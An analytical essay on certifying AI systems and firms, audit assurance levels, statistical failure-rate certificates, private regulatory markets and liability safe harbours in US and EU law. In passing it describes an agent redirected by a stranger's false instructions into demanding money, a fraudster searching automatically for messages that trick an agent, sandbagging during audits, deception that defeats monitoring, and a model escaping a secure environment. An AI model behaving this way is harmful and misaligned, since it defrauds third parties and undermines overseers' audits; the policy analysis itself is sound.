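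An auditor certifies a firm's governance infrastructure by reading release checklists, incident reports and records of launch decisions, then interviewing staff to check whether practice matches the paperwork. At Modelco, the auditor would ask what happened the last time safety staff objected to a launch. Most of this infrastructure changes slowly, so Brundage and colleagues suggest a thorough review once or twice a year, with extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. The certificate would be out of date if the firm disbanded its safety team, but not after an ordinary model update.

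Ball prefers to regulate the firm rather than individual models, partly because legal definitions of a frontier model go out of date quickly and a firm-wide check also covers models used only internally. The Hugging Face breach supports checking internal models, because it involved an unreleased model that a certificate for products on sale would not have covered. But a well-run firm can still release a dangerous model if nobody there knows how to test for the danger, so certifying a firm needs to include some testing of its models.

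Neither kind of certificate would have covered Parcelco's decision to let the agent email strangers, which did most to expose Hale. Someone has to examine the deployment to cover that. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) defines a deployment as a combination of the model, its data, the actions open to it, the human oversight, the shutdown controls and the intended use. A change to any of these can make the certificate out of date. If Parcelco let the agent issue refunds, it would need a new assessment even if Modelco had not changed the model.

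Under Saparning's scheme, an assessor scores the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. Approval requires every score to reach a minimum that depends on the use and the jurisdiction. The certificate has an expiry date, and the certifier can revoke it after an incident. The formula needs repair because it sets a minimum for the risk score, which it defines as the probability and severity of harm, so if applied literally it would make it easier for a more dangerous system to pass.

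The number of companies to assess is a bigger obstacle. If 5,000 companies build on Modelco's model and each assessment costs $20,000, assessing this one developer's customers would cost $100 million. Deployment certificates therefore make most sense where a mistake could do serious harm, for example in a hospital or a power grid.

### How hard the auditor looked

Two auditors can certify the same thing after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. The costs and dates below are their January 2026 estimates, and they describe the costs as very uncertain.

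| Level | Access and time | What the auditor could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to the model and selected documents, over weeks or a few months | Hidden models, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the system's workings, logs, decision records and staff, over months | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
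| AAL-3, high | Full access to models, records and staff, over years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks that extend to the hardware, by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels measure the auditor's confidence rather than safety. An auditor could be highly confident that a firm's safeguards are poor. A law requiring an AAL-2 audit would therefore need a separate rule about what the auditor had to find.

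At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one on sale. They also look for sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

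AAL-1 seems too weak to justify much legal protection, because a firm willing to mislead its auditor could pass. Cost is a poor reason for a large developer to stop at that level. A $1 million audit would cost Modelco 0.0025% of its annual revenue, though it would cost Sprig, a start-up, 5%.

### How many clean tests are enough

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that certificates state a numerical limit on a system's failure rate. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs over which it applies. A tester would then sample inputs from that range and calculate an upper limit on the system's true failure rate. The system would pass if this upper limit were no higher than the acceptable rate. Levy and Perl require a new test after each material update, which is fairly easy because the tester does not need to see inside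 the model. The authority would also have to state publicly how much failure it will accept.

A simple version of the calculation shows how much testing this takes. Suppose Parcelco wants a certificate that its agent wrongly demands money in response to at most 1 in 1,000 customer messages. The certifier draws messages at random from real traffic and sees no failures. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* clean results in a row would be 0.999^*n*. The certifier wants that chance to be no more than 5%, so that luck is an unlikely explanation for the clean run:

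*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The number of clean trials needed is roughly three divided by the claimed failure rate, so a claim of 1 in a million needs about 3 million. A certifier that planned to allow one failure would need about 4,740 trials to support the 1-in-1,000 claim. If Parcelco receives 20,000 messages a day, a certified rate of 1 in 1,000 would still allow 20 wrongful demands a day.

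The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the certifier writes 300 messages and rewords each one ten times. If the agent treats all ten versions alike, the 3,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 300, which supports a rate of 1 in 100. The certifier also cannot assume that wording makes no difference. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes of form switched leading language models between refusing and obeying harmful requests at rates of 5–20%.

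A test on random messages can't show how often an agent will fail against a fraudster, who chooses which messages to send. Suppose one message in 100,000 would trick the agent. A test of 2,995 random messages has a 97% chance of including none of these, so the agent will probably pass. But the fraudster can use software to try 300,000 variants, which gives a 95% chance of finding one that works, and then send it 10,000 times. The certified failure rate may be accurate for ordinary customers even though the agent fails on nearly every message from the fraudster.

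Levy and Perl explicitly exclude deliberate attacks from their certificate. A certificate against attackers has to describe the attack the system withstood, for example that five specialists failed to redirect the agent in 200 hours. That is useful, but it does not give a failure rate. The certificate can also become outdated even if the system does not change, because attackers get better tools.

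The number of samples required also makes very low failure rates impossible to certify in practice. Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and propose to calculate the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For an error of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the formula requires about 2.3×10^18 samples. Collecting them at a million a second would take 73,000 years.

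The method also assumes that the model's confidence in its best wrong answer follows a bell curve when the input varies. Language models often violate this assumption when the variation consists of typing errors. The formal guarantee then fails, although the estimates in one check were within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. The paper's worked example, an automatic braking system, is a proof of concept and did not certify a real product. For now, the method looks better suited to narrow systems with tolerable failure rates than to a general-purpose model.

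### Public agencies and European self-assessment

A public agency doesn't depend on fees from the firms it examines, and the law can give it the power to make them open their records. Its weakness is a lack of expertise. Hadfield and Clark argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments struggle to hire top engineers, and that engineers on the public payroll have little incentive to invent better ways of regulating. Pay is an obstacle, but an agency that only checks other people's work needs far fewer engineers than one that tests every model itself.

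The European Union's AI Act relies on a public agency, private certifiers and self-assessment. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and amendments in July 2026 expanded its enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk systems, the Act requires a "conformity assessment", a check against the legal requirements before the system goes on sale. The Act lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. For most of them, the developer does the check itself and signs a declaration.

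Outside certifiers, which the Act calls notified bodies, mainly assess products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices, and some biometric systems. National authorities approve these certifiers. Parcelco's customer-service agent is probably not high-risk. If Parcelco used AI to rank job applicants, that system would be high-risk, but its developer could still assess it without an outside certifier.

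Under the Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, except for certain changes that the developer of a system that keeps learning has planned and documented in advance. Without a substantial modification, a notified body's certificate can last up to four years for a listed use and five for a product. The software may change every week during that time, so how often it is reassessed depends largely on how strictly authorities interpret "substantial".

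The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses. The article reproduced by SpringLex (2024) requires it to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity to do the assessments. It has little evidence on either point so far, because the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* explains that important technical standards were not ready. Without them, companies could not be sure how to show that they complied, whether through self-assessment or an outside check.

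### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license competing private regulators. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license regulators whose methods could achieve them. Every AI firm covered would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which one and switch. The regulators would write the detailed rules, monitor their clients and impose penalties. They would compete on cost and efficiency, while licensing requirements would keep quality at an acceptable level. At the time, Clark was at Anthropic, which he had co-founded, and Hadfield was advising OpenAI, so both had ties to firms that these regulators would oversee.

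One attraction is that a regulator could work in several countries. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators of facial recognition, each with its own way of checking that the technology works equally well for different groups. One country licenses all seven, and another rejects the regulator that relies on panels of human judges. A developer that hires a regulator licensed in both countries can sell in both, without their governments having to agree on one law.

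The market suits harms that happen often enough to measure, such as fraud, much better than it suits catastrophes. Suppose a careful regulator's clients cause one catastrophe per 1,000 client-years, and a careless regulator's clients cause one per 100. If each regulator has ten clients for ten years, the careful one has a 90% chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 37% chance. The government would therefore learn little from a clean decade. It would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes the technical skill it had hoped to buy.

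Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators may help their clients cheat, and that two or three developers are too few to sustain competition. They suggest limiting each regulator's market share and making it easier for clients to switch regulators. Easier switching keeps prices down, but it also lets clients leave a strict regulator for a lenient one.

### Ball's collective penalty

Ball adapts the idea into a voluntary scheme. A government commission would license several private certifiers and periodically review them. Each certifier would audit its clients once a year, and certified developers would gain protection from some lawsuits. Ball also suggests limiting the share of a certifier's staff who have worked in the industry and keeping employees with recent industry experience off its board.

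The most unusual part of the scheme is the penalty for a negligent certifier. If the commission finds negligence, such as ignoring clients' violations, it can revoke the certifier's licence. Every client then loses its legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Ball wants this to prevent a race to the bottom in which developers choose the most lenient certifier. A developer would have reason to avoid a lax certifier because a disaster at another client could end its own protection.

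This works only if revocation is likely enough. Suppose a lax certifier saves Modelco $30 million a year, and losing protection would cost it $400 million, the most it stood to pay in the earlier case of 10,000 frauds. The lax certifier is the better deal unless the chance of revocation is above 7.5% a year, or roughly once in 13 years. Modelco would also lose far less than $400 million if it could move to another certifier before anyone was harmed. To deter Modelco much, revocation would have to remove clients' protection for harm that had already happened, which is harsh on careful clients.

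The rule works even less well against a certifier that has become too large to disqualify. If five of the six biggest developers used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission would be very reluctant to do it. Developers would know this, so the largest certifier would look like the safest choice even if it was lax. A penalty meant to spread developers across certifiers could therefore concentrate them at one.

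Hadfield and Clark's limit on market share would help. With a limit of one third, the six developers would need at least three certifiers. But each certifier would have only two of them as clients and could hardly afford to lose either. Milder penalties look more promising, because developers have more reason to fear a penalty that a commission would actually use. Hadfield and Clark would let governments attach conditions to a licence or suspend it. The commission could also stop a certifier from taking new clients while a rival re-audited the existing ones.

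### What private regulators should be paid for

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government could pay private regulators so that they invest in good tests. In the model, 50 regulators and 50 AI companies tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. A good regulator catches unsafe behaviour 60% of the time but spends 1 unit more than a poor one, which catches nothing. Companies can see which kind of regulator they have before they decide whether to take precautions.

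Bova and colleagues first tried a bounty of 1.2 units for catching unsafe behaviour. It failed because companies behaved safely whenever a good regulator was watching, so the regulator had nothing to catch, earned no bounty and lost the 1 unit it had invested. Regulators then stopped investing, and companies returned to unsafe behaviour.

The alternative "vigilant" incentive pays every regulator 1.2 units and takes the money back if the government discovers unsafe behaviour that the regulator missed. A good regulator whose client behaves safely keeps the payment and ends up 0.2 units ahead, while a poor regulator whose client behaves unsafely loses the payment and ends up with nothing. Many regulators chose to be good under this scheme, but not all did, partly because some grew complacent once their clients were behaving safely.

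Bova and colleagues also compared this market with a government regulator that was equally good at catching unsafe behaviour. Unlike the market, the regulator deterred all the unsafe behaviour that was bad for society on balance. But it also slowed companies down when speed was worth the risk in the model, so Bova and colleagues preferred the market. Their preference is less convincing for catastrophic risks, because in the basic model a disaster hurts only the company that causes it. When they added large harms to outsiders, over-regulation, the main objection to direct regulation, stopped being an important concern.

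The vigilant incentive only works if the government can find out what a regulator missed, so the government still needs its own experts. Ball's penalty is similar, since a certifier that negligently misses violations can lose its business. In Bova and colleagues' model, however, the government pays, and it wants violations found. American proposals generally have the developer pay, and a developer may prefer a certifier that misses them.

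### California's criteria and New York's bill

California's SB 813 was originally much closer to Ball's design than the final law is. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the January version, names Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. An earlier version would have had a state commission write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for assessing AI systems, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 813*. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, contains neither the commission nor the two standards.

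The state's Government Operations Agency will decide who qualifies as an IVO. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements and selection criteria. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess risk, have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and remain independent of the firms they assess. These criteria apply to the IVOs, and the law sets no level of safety that an AI system must reach. Two IVOs could therefore hold the same system to quite different standards and both remain qualified.

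An IVO may charge the firm it assesses a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and the IVO cannot depend on the firm for its operations or management. Each year the IVO must report changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs on grounds that include conflicts of interest, false statements, inadequate records and cybersecurity lapses. Working groups will advise on the standards and criteria. The law requires these groups to include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so firms that may later hire IVOs will help decide who can become one.

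The rule on fees prevents the crudest pressure, but Modelco can still choose its IVO and hire a different one next year. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid relying heavily on any one client, and note that other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. An IVO with six equally large clients would get about 17% of its fees from each, so one that served only the biggest developers would exceed even the 15% limit. They also want waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and progress by the end of 2026 towards paying auditors without relying on the firms they audit. California's law includes none of these measures, though the agency could add some to its criteria.

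Hiring an IVO is voluntary for developers under the California scheme, as the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* confirms. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), which went to committee on July 29, would require large frontier developers to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would report whether the developer had followed its own safety framework and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk were consistent with the verifier's findings. The developer would have to hand over unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary. The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing. State officials could see the full report, but it would be exempt from public records requests.

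Until 2029, a New York developer could pick any verifier, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. After that, it could use only verifiers that a state office had accredited. The office could bar a verifier's employees from joining a frontier developer for a period after they leave. Like California, New York would forbid fees that depend on the result.

New York's audits would be compulsory but narrower. Modelco could get a good report by fully following a safety framework that committed it to very little, whereas a California IVO could assess the risks of the model itself. The New York penalties are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs at least $1 million, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in penalties than it had saved.

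## Safe harbours and how much protection they give

Firms need a reason to accept the cost and scrutiny of an audit when certification is voluntary. American proposals often offer protection in court, but the amount varies widely, from a certificate that ends the victim's case to one that the jury considers alongside the other evidence.

### Five levels of protection

Suppose Ruth Hale sues Modelco because the email its model wrote cost her $40,000. Modelco held a valid certificate at the time. Without a safe harbour, she has a 30% chance of winning and, if she wins, can collect the full amount from Modelco. Ten thousand victims in her position would cost Modelco $120 million on average. The table shows how five kinds of safe harbour might change these figures, though all the odds are invented.

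| Protection for Modelco | What happens to Hale's claim | Assumed result | Average cost of 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | The court dismisses it at the start | No chance of winning | Legal fees only |
| Affirmative defence | It fails if Modelco proves that the certificate covered the model | 10% chance that the defence fails, then 30% chance of $40,000 | $12 million |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The court assumes that Modelco was careful until she shows otherwise | 20% chance of $40,000 | $80 million |
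| Damages cap of $30,000 | She can win, but collects no more than the cap | 30% chance of $30,000 | $90 million |
| Admissible evidence | The jury hears about the certificate and decides what it is worth | 27% chance of $40,000 | $108 million |

Immunity can stop a claim before the victim has seen any of the defendant's records. An affirmative defence can defeat a claim just as completely, but Modelco has to prove the facts behind it. Hale's lawyer will ask which version of the model wrote the email and whether the certificate covered that version. The records needed to answer those questions may also show what Modelco knew about the risk of fraud.

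A rebuttable presumption may give very little protection, depending on how much evidence it takes to defeat it. In a negligence case, Hale already has to prove that Modelco was careless. If any evidence of carelessness defeats the presumption, it adds almost nothing to her burden. The table assumes a stronger presumption, which only clear and convincing evidence can defeat. Even that gives Modelco little help against a strict product liability claim, which does not depend on carelessness.

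How much protection a damages cap gives depends on its size. With a cap of $10,000 per victim, the same claims would cost Modelco $30 million, far less than under the presumption. But most existing caps would not affect Hale. Ball notes that many states have capped punitive damages and non-economic damages, such as those for pain and suffering, but Hale is only asking for her money back.

The exceptions to a safe harbour matter as much as whether it is called an immunity or an affirmative defence. An immunity that a firm loses through gross negligence can be weaker than an affirmative defence that it loses only by causing harm on purpose. The choice of which firms to protect also matters. If the law protects Modelco but not Parcelco, and Parcelco is jointly liable, Hale can collect the full $40,000 from Parcelco, so the safe harbour shifts the cost from the developer to its customer.

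### Protection from regulators

Some safe harbours protect a firm only from the government. The European Union's AI Act gives high-risk systems that follow the official European standards a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must presume that they meet the legal requirements those standards cover. A developer could use the presumption against a regulator who threatened a fine, but it would not defeat a victim's claim for compensation. Those claims fall under separate rules, including the revised directive on product liability, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. The presumption has had little effect because the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

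Developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show the regulator that they comply with the EU AI Act, but this does not protect them from claims by people their models harm.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids a short list of practices, such as deploying AI with the intention of encouraging suicide or crime. A firm has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or a similar framework. Lawyers often describe this defence as a reward for following the NIST framework, but following it is not enough on its own. Testing can also support the defence, whether or not the firm follows the framework.

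Only the Texas Attorney General can enforce the Act, so the defence protects only against action by the state. Hale could not sue under the Act, but the defence would not stop her from suing for negligence.

The federal government may be moving in the same direction. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body, has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. When a regulator forgives a fine in return for a prompt report, the public benefits. Taking away Hale's claim is harder to justify, because she loses $40,000 and someone else benefits.

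### Ball's bargain

Ball's 2025 proposal would prevent victims from bringing tort claims (private claims for wrongful injury, including negligence and product liability) against a certified developer over other people's misuse of its models. The developer would lose this immunity if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence (an extreme departure from ordinary care). The certifier could also withdraw the immunity if the developer stopped meeting its standards.

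Under Ball's proposal, certified developers would still face suits under consumer protection and civil rights statutes. They would also remain liable for harm from their own use of their models. Ball's example is a model that escapes from a secure environment and harms outsiders, which is quite close to what happened at Hugging Face more than a year later.

Modelco's protection against Hale would depend on the meaning of misuse. The fraudster, who was not a customer of Modelco or Parcelco, redirected an agent with false instructions. Ball's wording covers misuse by others in general, and the paper names fraud among the relevant harms, so Hale's claim would probably fail. But Ball also lists resistance to this kind of attack among the safeguards for which only a developer can take primary responsibility. Hale's lawyer could argue that the model lacked a safeguard Modelco should have built,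 and that this was a defect rather than misuse. A statute based on the proposal would have to settle whether such cases count as misuse.

If the court called it misuse, Hale would need to prove something like gross negligence. Suppose Modelco's tests showed that strangers could redirect the model in 3% of attempts, and Modelco released it after adding a filter that cut the figure to 1%. A jury might well find that careless, but would be much less likely to find it an extreme departure from ordinary care, especially if competitors did no better.

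Ball also describes weaker versions of the bargain. Full protection could stop at $500 million in property damage, or at some number of deaths. Above that point, the developer would get only a presumption of reasonable care, or nothing. It would take 12,500 frauds like Hale's to reach the $500 million limit, and the law would have to count them as one incident. Ball acknowledges that a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit.

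Alternatively, a rebuttable presumption could replace the immunity and apply to all tort claims. Ball thinks some developers might then decline to take part, which seems right because a presumption may change little.

### The platform argument

Ball's main argument for immunity is that AI is a platform technology, like electricity, the telephone or the railway. If someone defrauds thousands of people by telephone, the victims cannot sue the phone company. An electricity company may have to pay if its badly maintained wires start a fire, but not if a customer misuses the power. Ball's explanation is that such technologies have so many uses that statutes and regulation deal with misuse better than lawsuits do. On this view, AI developers should have the same protection.

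The argument first requires AI to resemble these platforms in the ways that matter. AI has a similarly wide range of uses, because a general-purpose model can help with almost any task and other companies build their products on it. But an AI provider can see and control more of what its customers do. A power company supplies the same current to a hospital and a fraudster, and cannot tell what either does with it. Modelco's model received the fraudster's instructions and generated the demand for money. Modelco can train the model to refuse, filter its output and suspend accounts. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards a developer might provide, which is something nobody expects of a power company.

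Open-weight models fit the comparison better, because their developers usually cannot monitor or stop users after release. But they still decide which safeguards to build in and whether to publish the weights.

The argument also relies on the protection that existing platforms enjoy, such as telephone and power companies, which are generally not liable for their customers' crimes. But traditional telephone companies generally have to serve the public on equal terms, and wiretapping law restricts when they can listen to calls. It would be unfair to blame them for conversations they could neither overhear nor refuse to carry. Modelco can choose its customers and scan much of what they send. The rules have become stricter even for telephone companies. In 2019, Congress required them to adopt technology to authenticate callers because of fraudulent automated calls.

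Ball acknowledges that many platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. Congress has not yet regulated AI in a comparable way, which weakens the premise that regulation handles misuse better than lawsuits. Under Ball's scheme, private certifiers' standards would fill the gap. That could work if the standards were strict, but a developer could choose among certifiers or stay out of the scheme, whereas a telephone company cannot choose its regulator.

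Finally, Ball argues that liability for misuse would have no natural limit. Ball imagines a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the person who sells the water should be liable for everything people later do with their minds. The seller clearly should not be, but negligence law would not impose that liability. A negligent seller is liable for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented, and the water seller's only possible precaution is to close the spring, whereas Modelco can take many others.

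Ball answers that courts limit liability to what a company could foresee, and almost any misuse of intelligence is foreseeable. That is a real difficulty, but liability also requires a duty, and Hale would still struggle to show that Modelco owed her one.

Ball's practical complaints about lawsuits are more persuasive. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries. In the 1980s, uncertainty over liability left makers of vaccines and aircraft struggling to buy insurance. Victims also have reason to sue the richest company rather than the one most at fault. Ball's example is Manus, an agent that the Chinese start-up Monica AI built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a firm had used Manus in a way that caused harm, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, however small its part.

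Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. By Ball's figures, victims receive about half of what defendants pay in tort cases, compared with 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. But this supports a compensation fund rather than immunity, because the vaccine programme pays people without a trial, while Ball's safe harbour would pay Hale nothing.

Ball is right that developers face a lot of uncertainty, and that it will probably affect open-weight models most. Developers of closed models can nearly always add stronger safeguards, so a jury might treat any open release as careless. Ball also warns that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by more than a month in its competition with China. This seems overstated, because a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts and an appeal court can reverse it. A run of very large verdicts would be a better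 reason for a damages cap.

### How California dropped the shield

The first version of California's SB 813, in March 2025, offered protection close to immunity. The state Attorney General would designate private certifiers, which the bill called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. In a suit over personal injury or property damage, a defendant would have an affirmative defence if a certifier had certified the AI system at the time of the injury. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". The defence would apply to all such claims except those alleging intentional misconduct.

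In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), staff objected that the shield also covered deployers and users. In their example, a company notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable. Staff also thought the shield would discourage deployers from looking for faults in certified systems, because their findings might later help to prove intent. This is a serious flaw because the deployer is often the first to see a system fail.

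Oddly, the shield also applied only to claims for personal injury and property damage. Hale's loss was purely financial, so she could probably have kept her claim while the pedestrian's family lost theirs.

Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, opposed the bill. It argued that a company can already tell a court it met a good safety standard, which the court can treat as reasonable care. The bill's defence would matter most when the certifier's standard was inadequate, which is when victims most need to sue. Consumer and children's groups added that the defence would protect even reckless developers. A certified developer could cut corners to beat a competitor and still escape liability, as long as it did not intend the harm.

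Business groups also opposed the bill, although many of their members could have used the protection. They objected mainly to the certifiers. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted definitions of "heightened care" and "significant harm", and doubted that the Attorney General's office had the technical expertise to approve certifiers. TechNet, a technology trade association, preferred established standards bodies and feared that the new certifiers would under-represent industry.

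Another reason may have been that a voluntary standard tends to become less voluntary in court, because a victim's lawyer can ask why the defendant did not meet it. The Chamber raised a similar concern about a later version when it asked whether the state's standards would become "de facto regulatory benchmarks", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). A company that expected to win most of its cases anyway might reasonably have preferred neither the shield nor the standard.

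At the hearing on April 29, 2025, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, and the committee approved the bill 10–0. The presumption covered only developers. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a plaintiff could overcome it by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

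This looks like the weak kind of presumption. Hale could probably have overcome it by calling an expert witness to testify that a careful developer would have stopped its model from demanding money from strangers. She would have needed a witness like that in any negligence case. The amendment therefore removed most of the shield's value but kept the full certification process.

Appropriations staff warned that the presumption could encourage claims and make trials more complex, at a cost to the courts of about $10,500 for each day in court. A presumption in favour of defendants seems unlikely to attract plaintiffs, but arguments over certificates could lengthen a trial. The committee held the bill on May 23, according to Plural Policy.

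When the bill moved again in January 2026, it no longer contained the presumption. The California Senate Rules Committee recorded that TechNet still opposed the bill, now partly because it "lacks clear incentives". That criticism was fair, since a developer would have gained little from certification except reputation. Consumer Attorneys of California was still listed as an opponent that month, but was not on the Assembly committee's list in July.

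The Assembly committee proposed the sentence that now governs lawsuits. In the final text on GovBuddy, an auditor's compliance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that the audited AI system caused harm. Failure to meet a standard does not by itself create liability, which partly addresses the business groups' objections. The Senate gave final approval by 37 votes to none.

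Courts would probably have admitted this evidence without the new sentence, which mainly stops Modelco from claiming that an audit settles the case and Hale from claiming that it is irrelevant. The audit may well help Hale. If the auditor warned Modelco that outsiders could redirect the model, the report would be strong evidence that Modelco could foresee the fraud.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. But courts may not see many of these audits before 2028, when the criteria for IVOs are due.

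### Immunity in return for documents

Two other bills would give developers stronger protection than California does without requiring an outside audit. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from claims over errors made by AI that professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use to serve clients.

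The developer would have to publish a specification of how the model should behave and a model card, which summarises how the developer built and tested the model and where the model performs poorly. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures and update the documents within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered failure. Recklessness, wilful misconduct and fraud would end the protection. The Act would not affect Hale, who was not a professional's client. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse in early January.

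Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, covers much larger harms. Under the bill, which OpenAI backed, a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

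This threshold is backwards because it protects developers from liability for larger harms but not smaller ones. If a model helped someone make a chemical weapon that killed 99 people and injured nobody else, the developer would face ordinary liability, but if the weapon killed 100, a merely negligent developer would be immune. Hale would keep her claim because her loss was so small. The bill creates no fund to pay the victims of the largest harms, though one could defend the immunity by arguing that no company could pay for them.

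The developer would have to publish a safety protocol and follow it until the model's release, then publish a report on its assessments. It could redact trade secrets and proprietary information from both documents, and could skip both if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. The protocol has to describe how the developer will monitor a deployed model, but the immunity does not depend on following the protocol after release. The developer could therefore stop monitoring after release and keep its immunity, unless a court found that reckless.

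A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, though the bill does not require good results. It could instead agree to be bound by the safety requirements in the European Union's code of practice, so a way of satisfying a European regulator would also give it immunity from victims' claims in the United States.

Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, quotes OpenAI's argument that the approach in SB 3444 reduces serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed SB 3261, which would make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores the defendant's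 state of mind. SB 3444 would instead require victims to prove intent or recklessness.

Illinois's SB 3444 never received a committee vote. It went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22 after missing a series of deadlines, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Legislators instead passed SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported. It requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers but gives victims no new right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

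| Law or bill | What the firm must do | What it gets | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (federal) | Publish documents and tell professionals about known failures | Immunity for errors in professional use | Not passed; lapses in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a safety protocol, follow it until release and publish a report | Immunity for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly | Returned to the Assignments Committee in May 2026 |
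| Texas AI Act | Find its own violation in an internal review and follow a recognised risk framework | A defence against the state | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Undergo an audit to a recognised standard | Evidence for a court to weigh | In force from January 2027 |

Ohio also has a proposal for independent verifiers, HB 628, which TechNet cited, among other schemes, when it opposed SB 813 in July 2026. TechNet worried that each state would develop its own idea of best practice. Safe harbours would make these differences matter more, because each state decides how much protection a certificate gives in its courts. If Ohio gave certified developers a strong presumption of reasonable care, the same certificate would still be only evidence in California.

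### What publication is worth

A published document can reasonably reduce a developer's liability when it warns someone who can act on the warning. Suppose a model card discloses that the model often gets children's drug doses wrong. A doctor can then check each dose, and deserves much of the blame for an overdose if they ignore the warning. The RISE Act relies on this reasoning but protects developers too much. If the developer could have fixed the fault for $10,000 but only disclosed it, the patient would have a claim against the developer only if its conduct was reckless.

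The reasoning fails altogether for strangers. Hale had no reason to read Modelco's safety protocol, and reading it would not have protected her. The same is true of people near a chemical attack. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis that SB 3444 asked very little of developers in return for near-total protection from liability for extreme events. That seems correct, since a developer could gain immunity by promising to run one easy test, running it and publishing the result.

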